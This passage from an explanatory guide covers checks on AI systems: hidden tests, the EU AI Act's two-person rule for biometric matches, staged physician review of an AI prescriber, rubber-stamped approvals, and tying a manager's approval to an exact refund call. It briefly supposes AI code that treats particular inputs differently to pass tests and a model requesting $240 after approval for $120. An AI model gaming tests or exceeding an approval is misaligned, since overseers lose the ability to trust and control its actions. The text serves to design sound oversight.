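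The team also has to decide how much to tell the assistant after a failure. In the BOBA study, telling models only that verification had failed, then allowing one repair attempt, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. In further experiments with two models, naming the failing tests once worked about as well as repeating the bare message three times. But each test the harness reveals becomes a visible test, so the team needs to keep some tests hidden for the final check.

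Even hidden tests can't stop code from treating particular inputs differently. New inputs for each run make memorised answers useless, but if the code is wrong only for a rare input, the tests may never include that input.

### When the check is a person

Some decisions go to a person because no software check is good enough. That person's approval then becomes the required check, and its receipt shows that someone approved but not that they examined anything.

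Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification. The European Commission's *Recital 17* page describes this as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. For example, a camera system might match faces in a crowd to a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

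The rule does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a law amending the Act, in force since 27 July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for this group of high-risk systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

A second reviewer catches more false matches when the two reviewers judge separately. Suppose each misses one false match in ten. If they work independently, both miss the same one about once in a hundred. If the second simply agrees with the first, together they still miss one in ten. Software can help by hiding the first verdict until the second reviewer has recorded theirs, but this doesn't help if both look at the same blurred photograph and make the same mistake.

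Human checks can also loosen as experience builds up. Suppose an AI system may prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of mild topical ones. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

Only approval in advance can stop a bad prescription from reaching the patient, though later review can correct it and reveal a pattern. The early stage is too short to reveal rare mistakes reliably. If the system made a serious mistake in 1% of cases, there would be a 37% chance that the first 100 patients included none. A weekly sample of 20 would include a mistake only about once every five or six weeks. The short list of mild treatments therefore probably does more for safety than the reviews, because it limits the harm of a mistake that nobody catches.

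### Approvals given without reading

People can also approve things without looking at them. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had selected the requests, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. A log of those decisions could be complete and genuine, with a qualified doctor's name on every entry, and still not show whether the doctor had opened the patient's file.

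A careful reviewer can also miss things when software selects what they see. Dhuri read the assistants' final messages to confirm labels such as "asked a person before a destructive action", but at first checked only the labels that a program had applied. A later search found 70 places where the program might have missed a label, and 68 of them should have had one. The program had found 7 of the final 28 requests for confirmation. A shop that sends managers only the refunds its software flags as suspicious has the same problem, so it should also send a few that the software didn't flag.

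An approval can also go to something other than what the person had in mind. Suppose the shop's model asks a manager, "OK to refund the customer for the damaged lamp?" The manager says yes, thinking of $120, and the model requests $240. The harness can prevent this by tying the approval to the exact action:

1. The model requests `issue_refund` for order 7731 and $240, and the gate holds the call because it needs approval.
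2. The harness writes the question for the manager from the call itself and the shop's database: "Refund $240 on order 7731, two lamps, paid $240, nothing refunded so far?"
3. If the manager agrees, the harness stores the approval with a single-use keyed code like Shu's, which covers the exact call and the facts behind it. The gate then refuses the refund if the amount or the order has changed.

This ensures that the manager approved the action that runs, but it can't make the manager read the question. Asking less often probably helps. If a manager has to approve 300 refunds a day and spends 30 seconds on each, the job takes two and a half hours, and it is tempting to click through them. With a limit that sends only the ten largest to the manager, it takes five minutes. The shop can also measure attention by mixing in test requests that the manager ought to refuse, such as a refund larger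 than the order, with the payment switched off. If the manager approves three out of ten, the shop has a rough estimate of how often the manager approves refunds that should be refused.
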